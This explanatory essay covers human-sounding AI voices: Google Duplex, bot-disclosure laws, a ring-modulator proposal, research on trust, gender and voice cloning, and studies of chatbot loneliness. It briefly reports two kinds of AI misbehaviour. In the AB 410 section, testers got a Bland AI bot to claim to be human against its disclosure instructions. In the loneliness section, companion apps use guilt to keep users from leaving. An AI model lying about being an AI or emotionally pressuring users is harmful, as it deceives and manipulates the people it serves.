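In May 2018, at Google's annual developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played a recording of Duplex, an experimental part of Google Assistant, booking an appointment at a hair salon. The receptionist did not know she was talking to software, according to Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*. The audience cheered, but others asked whether software that can pass for a person should have to identify itself. BNN Bloomberg (2018) reported that Google's executives did not yet have a clear answer.

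Duplex was a chain of separate models, like ChatGPT's first voice mode. In *Google Duplex*, Leviathan and Matias (2018) explain that a neural network trained on anonymised phone conversations helped choose the replies. The voice combined speech from Tacotron and WaveNet with an older method, joining recorded pieces together. Google's engineers added the "hmm" and "uh" that made Duplex sound so human, and these also covered joins between very different recordings and pauses when the system needed more time to work out an answer.

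The engineers also adjusted Duplex's timing. After a simple "hello?", it could reply in less than a tenth of a second, sometimes by using a faster, less reliable model. After a complicated sentence, it sometimes waited longer than it needed to, because an instant reply sounded unnatural. It could hold conversations like these only about a few subjects, such as restaurant bookings, haircuts and holiday opening hours.

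Critics objected that the people who answered these calls had not been told they were talking to a machine. The writer Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying", according to The Week's *Google’s human-mimicking Duplex AI will tell people it’s a robot*. In its announcement, Google had called transparency important but had not said what Duplex would tell people. The company then promised to build in disclosure and make sure the system was "appropriately identified", but it still did not explain how, according to BuzzFeed News' *Google Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*.

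When Google began testing Duplex with selected businesses that summer, the calls opened with words such as "I'm the Google Assistant, calling to make a reservation for a client", but the voice kept its hesitations. Scott Huffman, the vice president in charge of the Assistant's engineering, said Google had tried a plainly digital voice, but many people hung up or did not complete the booking. He gave no figures, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the voice. Huffman also said, in Popular Science's *This is what it’s like to speak with Google’s reservation-making AI service*, that Google was not trying to impersonate anyone.

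Google did not always clearly keep its promise. In one of the first calls after the public release in November 2018, Duplex mentioned Google and a possible recording but never said that the caller was automated, according to Slashdot's *Google Is Being Vague With Disclosure In Early Real-World Duplex Calls*. A person who hears that someone is "calling from Google" may well assume the caller is an employee.

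Some of the callers were people. In 2019 *The New York Times* tested the service for *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)*. When a restaurant worker asked one caller, an Irish man, whether he was a robot, he laughed and said he was not. Because Duplex sounded human, the reporters still suspected that he was a robot, but Google confirmed that he worked in a call centre. Google said that people started about 25 per cent of Duplex calls and stepped in during about 15 per cent of the rest. Software therefore handled about 64 per cent of calls (0.75 × 0.85) from start to finish.

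### What does California's bot law require?

California passed a law on undisclosed bots, Senate Bill 1001, in September 2018, which took effect the following July. News coverage often linked it to Duplex, but the law probably doesn't cover a call like the one Pichai played. The table compares the conditions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018) with a Duplex call to a restaurant. Someone breaks the law only if all the conditions apply.

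| Condition in the law | Duplex booking a table |
|---|---|
| An automated online account contacts someone online | Doubtful, because the restaurant answers an ordinary phone |
| The user intends to mislead the person about the bot's artificial identity | Arguable if the call does not disclose it |
| The aim is to deceive the person about the content of the message | No, because the booking is genuine |
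| The purpose is to encourage a sale or influence a vote | Possibly, because a booking usually leads to a sale |

The law does not hold anyone liable who clearly discloses the bot, and it places no duty on the companies that host websites and apps.

California has a separate, older rule for automatic dialling machines that play recorded messages. A person must first speak to whoever answers, ask whether they agree to hear the message, and tell them if it uses an artificial voice. The rule suits a recorded advertisement but is a poor fit for a machine that holds a conversation, since there is no finished recording to consent to.

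A 2025 bill, AB 410, would have gone much further by requiring bots that people could reasonably mistake for a human to identify themselves at the start, answer truthfully when asked, and never mislead anyone about what they were. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410* (2025) gives the example of a customer service bot from Bland AI. In a mock call from a dermatology office, testers easily got the bot to claim that it was human, although it had been instructed to disclose that it was AI.

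The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that a rule for all bots, rather than only deceptive ones, would violate the constitutional right to free speech. It pointed out that some chatbots only pass on answers that people wrote. The committee replied that the bill would not restrict what a bot could talk about, as long as people knew it was a bot. The bill stalled in another committee in August 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

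California passed a narrower law on companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship with the user. It has applied since January 2026 and includes disclosure requirements. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025), a law firm's summary, says the law excludes simple voice assistants that don't sustain a relationship. The European Union has a broader rule in Article 50 of the AI Act, which requires systems that talk directly to people to disclose that they are AI unless this is obvious.

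### Should a machine sound like a machine?

A spoken announcement comes once, usually at the start, and a busy restaurant worker may miss it. In *AIs and Robots Should Sound Robotic* (2025), security specialist Bruce Schneier and computer scientist Barath Raghavan propose a signal that lasts for the whole conversation. Every talking AI would pass its voice through a ring modulator, the effect used for the Daleks' voices in the 1960s television series *Doctor Who*.

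A ring modulator multiplies the voice by a steady tone. In one simple version, the program mixes the result with the original:

output = (1 − d) × voice + d × voice × sin(2πft)

Here f is the frequency of the tone, t is the time in seconds, and d is the strength of the effect. Schneier and Raghavan suggest a frequency between 30 and 80 hertz and a strength of at least 20 per cent.

The multiplication turns each frequency in the voice into two new ones, one higher and one lower by f, the modulator's frequency. When a person speaks at a pitch of 200 hertz, the vowels contain frequencies at 200, 400, 600 and so on. A 30-hertz modulator adds 170 and 230, 370 and 430, 570 and 630, and so on. These are not multiples of 200, so the voice sounds rough and metallic. With the effect at 25 per cent, the original frequencies keep three quarters of their strength, and each new one has an eighth of the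 original strength.

The effect is easy to compute, works in any language and should be recognisable within about a second. It should also survive a phone call better than many watermarks, because the frequencies it adds are close to those of the voice. Above all, listeners need no software to notice it. Schneier and Raghavan also argue on moral grounds that people should always know whether they are talking to a person or an AI, because an AI, unlike a person, cannot be a friend.

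A reader of Schneier's blog objected that such voices are grating. That would matter most to people who listen for hours, including many blind people. Schneier and Raghavan say the effect does not make speech harder to understand, but their essay reports no listening test. At 900 words per minute, a word lasts about two cycles of a 30-hertz tone, so the effect could interfere with very fast speech even if harmless at a normal pace.

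Schneier and Raghavan don't expect fraudsters to use the modulator, but they think most AI speech will come from large companies that could use it. But if those companies did, people might treat a voice without the effect as proof of a human speaker, which would help anyone using an unmarked clone. The proposal would also need an exception for people who speak through a device. Stephen Hawking chose to keep his robotic voice, but many others want one that sounds like their own.

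*What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on voice and self-diagnosis, describes a similar idea in medicine, that AI systems advising patients should have distinctly non-human features. Supporters argue that human-like systems carry over prejudices about who looks or sounds trustworthy and may compete with the patient's relationship with a doctor.

Most companies have moved the other way. In early 2025 the Californian start-up Sesame demonstrated a voice designed to imitate breaths and chuckles, stumble over words and correct itself. Apple gives listeners some choice through Siri's expressivity slider, which Greenbaum (2026) describes in *How To Unlock More Siri Voice Options In iOS 27* as making the voice more natural or more robotic.

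### Do people trust a human-like voice more?

People usually prefer human-like voices. *Robot Voices in Daily Life* (2022) compared five robot voices and found that listeners rated the more realistic ones as more pleasant and less eerie, and were more willing to accept robots that had them. *The Human Takes It All* (2020) also found that listeners preferred human-like synthetic voices. These results give little support to the "uncanny valley", the idea that something almost human is more disturbing than something plainly artificial. But even the most realistic voice did not remove people's doubts about using robots for work such as caregiving.

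Evidence on trust is less clear. *Talking body* cites two pooled analyses of earlier research. One covers 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants. The other covers 108 samples, totaling about 11,000 people, who dealt with robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service. In both, human-like features increased trust. But those features included faces, bodies and manners as well as voices, so the averages do not show the effect of voice alone.

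*Voice and Choice*, a paper on virtual health assistants, reports conflicting results from studies that compare human and synthetic voices. Two found no difference in trust or likeability, while two others, including one by Do and colleagues, found that people trusted the synthetic voice less. But the two voices in Do and colleagues' study differed by 79 per cent in pitch and 8 per cent in speed, so listeners may have been reacting to the pitch rather than to the fact that the voice was synthetic. A fair test would match the voices in everything except how they were made.

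Trusting a voice is also different from doing what it suggests. *What's the Difference?* cites a survey of research that found human-like voices generally more likeable and often more credible, but the evidence that they were more persuasive was inconsistent. Tone may matter as much as realism. *Talking body* describes an experiment in which people kept trusting a voice that sounded as if the speaker was smiling, even after they had evidence that the system was untrustworthy.

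Some legislators worry that lifelike voices will lead people to reveal more about themselves. The California committee warned that callers who believe they are talking to a person may give away passwords or financial details. This is plausible, but whether people confide more in a human-like voice they know is AI is a separate question. In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and MIT, participants who typed to ChatGPT showed more signs of emotion per message than those who spoke to it, according to OpenAI's summary. This result does not suggest that speaking makes people reveal more, though emotion is only a rough guide to that.

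### Gender and accent

The Speak & Spell and DECtalk had male voices by default, partly because early synthesizers produced female voices badly. By the 2010s, many assistants had female voices. Calm female voices were already familiar from machines such as fighter jets, where a recorded alto tells the pilot to pull up (Nautilus, *How Talking Machines Got Their Voices*, 2025).

UNESCO, the United Nations' education and culture agency, criticised female voice assistants in a 2019 report, *I'd Blush If I Could*. The title was Siri's standard reply to certain insults, spoken in its default female voice. UN News' *Are robots sexist?* quotes Saniye Gülser Corat, then UNESCO's director of gender equality, as saying that assistants' "hardwired subservience" influenced how people spoke to female voices. According to Neowin's *UN body raises concerns over digital assistants defaulting to female voices*,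 the report also argued that a female voice makes women the face of errors in products designed mostly by men.

UNESCO asked companies to stop making assistants female by default and to consider a neutral voice. Real Homes' *Female AI voices on smart speakers reinforce gender stereotypes says study* notes that UNESCO also wanted devices to announce at the start that the user was talking to a machine. It was easy to check that most assistants were female by default, although there were exceptions, such as Siri's first British voice, which was male. It is much harder to establish how these voices affect the way people treat women, because a person who is rude to Alexa may simply be rude to machines.

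Apple ended Siri's female default for English in 2021 with iOS 14.5. New users had to choose a voice during setup, from a list that labelled the voices by number rather than gender. Devices already in use kept their existing voice unless the owner changed it. In 2022 Apple added an American voice that many listeners found hard to identify as male or female.

Accent can also affect trust. In *Ick bin een Berlina*, researchers filmed a robot describing a painting and gave it one man's voice, recorded in both standard German and the Berlin dialect. Participants who spoke the dialect well tended to find the dialect-speaking robot more trustworthy. *How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?*, a 2025 review, reports that people generally prefer voices similar to their own. No single default accent will suit everyone, and a local accent does not always please local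 listeners either, since the blind participants in Google's 2014 and 2015 study ranked non-standard accents low.

Companies have spent years deciding what sounds human, but today's assistants use only one of the many kinds of voice they could have built. Researchers Stina Hasse Jørgensen and Frederik Juutilainen discuss alternatives in AIhub's *The Good Robot podcast* (2025).

### Whose voice is it?

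Three disputes since 2021 concern people whose voices the public hears or thinks it hears. One involves Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor who recorded speech in 2018 for the Institute of Acoustics, a Chinese research body, and understood that it was for translation. She later heard what she recognised as her voice on TikTok, where users could make it read out any text they typed, including obscenities. Susan Bennett had made a similar discovery in 2011, when she learned that her recordings had become Siri.

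Standing sued TikTok's owner, ByteDance, in May 2021. TikTok soon replaced the voice, and the two sides settled that September without publishing the terms. No court decided whether TikTok needed her permission.

The dispute over Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices, was about whether it imitated the actor Scarlett Johansson, who had not recorded it. In September 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Johansson to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and she declined. She had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. OpenAI released Sky later that month, but it attracted far more attention in May 2024, when the company demonstrated GPT-4o and Altman posted the single word "her" on the same day.

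Johansson said that even her closest friends could not tell Sky's voice from hers, and her lawyers asked OpenAI how it had made the voice. OpenAI withdrew Sky but denied that it was an imitation. The company said another actor had recorded it in her natural voice, and *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had hired her months before Altman approached Johansson. The actor's agent said nobody had mentioned Johansson or the film to her.

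The broadcaster NPR had a laboratory at Arizona State University compare Sky with the voices of about 600 actors. Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98 per cent of the others, but Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's often scored higher. The result supports the people who heard a resemblance, but it can't show whether OpenAI intended one. Altman's request and his post suggest that he at least welcomed the association. If the other actor was using her natural voice, a rule against similar voices could also unfairly deprive her of work.

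An Amazon demonstration raised the question of consent after death. At a conference in June 2022, Rohit Prasad, then Alexa's head scientist, showed a video in which a boy asks Alexa to have his grandmother finish reading *The Wizard of Oz*, and Alexa continues in her voice. Prasad said the system could learn a voice from less than a minute of speech. He also said that AI could not take away the pain of loss but could make memories last.

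Some viewers of Amazon's video found the idea comforting, and others found it disturbing. An old recording plays something the grandmother chose to say, but a synthetic version of her voice can read words she never saw. She may have agreed to this before she died, as people who bank their voices often do, but the video did not mention permission. Amazon gave no release date for the feature.

### Does talking to ChatGPT make people lonelier?

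A voice that laughs and responds to the user's mood could comfort lonely people, or it could encourage them to spend less time with others. The OpenAI and MIT trial tested both possibilities. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging one. Each participant discussed either personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people each.

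The researchers asked participants to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day, and most did little more than that. Together they exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, about 11 per person per day. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which resembles addiction.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, the revised version of the March 2025 paper, reports no significant effect of either voice or topic on any of the four outcomes, so the trial is not good evidence that voice helps or that it harms. The March version reported that voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but that this advantage shrank with heavy use, especially for the neutral voice. News reports widely repeated that earlier finding.

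The study also doesn't rule out a small effect. If about 327 people used each of the three modes, a simple comparison of two modes would reliably detect a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's scores vary. The study could easily have missed a smaller difference, or an effect that takes more than four weeks or more than a few minutes of use a day to appear.

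Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever mode they were in. Those who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it also tended to be more dependent on it. But the researchers did not randomly assign use, trust or attraction. Heavy use may make people lonelier, or lonely people may use the chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how lonely participants would have been without one.

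In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with a companion chatbot every day for three weeks or to play word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social lives. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on attachment to AI, the word games had proved more habit-forming four weeks later. The same review describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional pressure, such as guilt, when users tried to say goodbye.

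Other studies are less reassuring about companionship. 404 Media reports an experiment in which new university students felt less lonely after texting a random fellow student, but not after texting a chatbot. In a separate study of more than 2,000 people over 12 months, those who used chatbots more were also lonelier. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI companions to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. The last two results are associations, like the finding about heavy users in the OpenAI and MIT trial.

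None of these studies replicates the comparison between voice and text. Guingrich and Graziano's participants typed, as did the students. The OpenAI and MIT trial also used voice models that predate GPT-Live, so its results may not apply to the voices people hear in late 2026.

### What do people now believe about voices on the phone?

Surveys provide more information about fraud than about what people assume when they answer a call. Arshad reports that Gallup's survey of 2025 scams found that the risk of losing money did not vary with age. The survey's figures reflect what people think happened to them and don't measure whether they would expect an unknown caller to be human.

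Broader surveys suggest that people want to know when they are dealing with AI and doubt that they can tell. In a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, 76 per cent of American adults said it was extremely or very important to be able to distinguish AI-made pictures, videos and text from those made by people, but just over half had little or no confidence that they could do so. Pew did not ask about voices. In a 2023 survey of about 7,000 people in seven countries by McAfee, which sells security software, 70 per cent were not confident that they could tell a cloned voice from a real one.

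These surveys can't show how expectations have changed, because they asked different questions of different people. No survey from before Duplex seems to have asked whether people assumed a human-sounding caller was human, so there is nothing to compare today's answers with. Müller and Choong's listening game ran in both 2021 and 2026, but its players knew that some of the voices were fake, which people answering the phone usually don't know.
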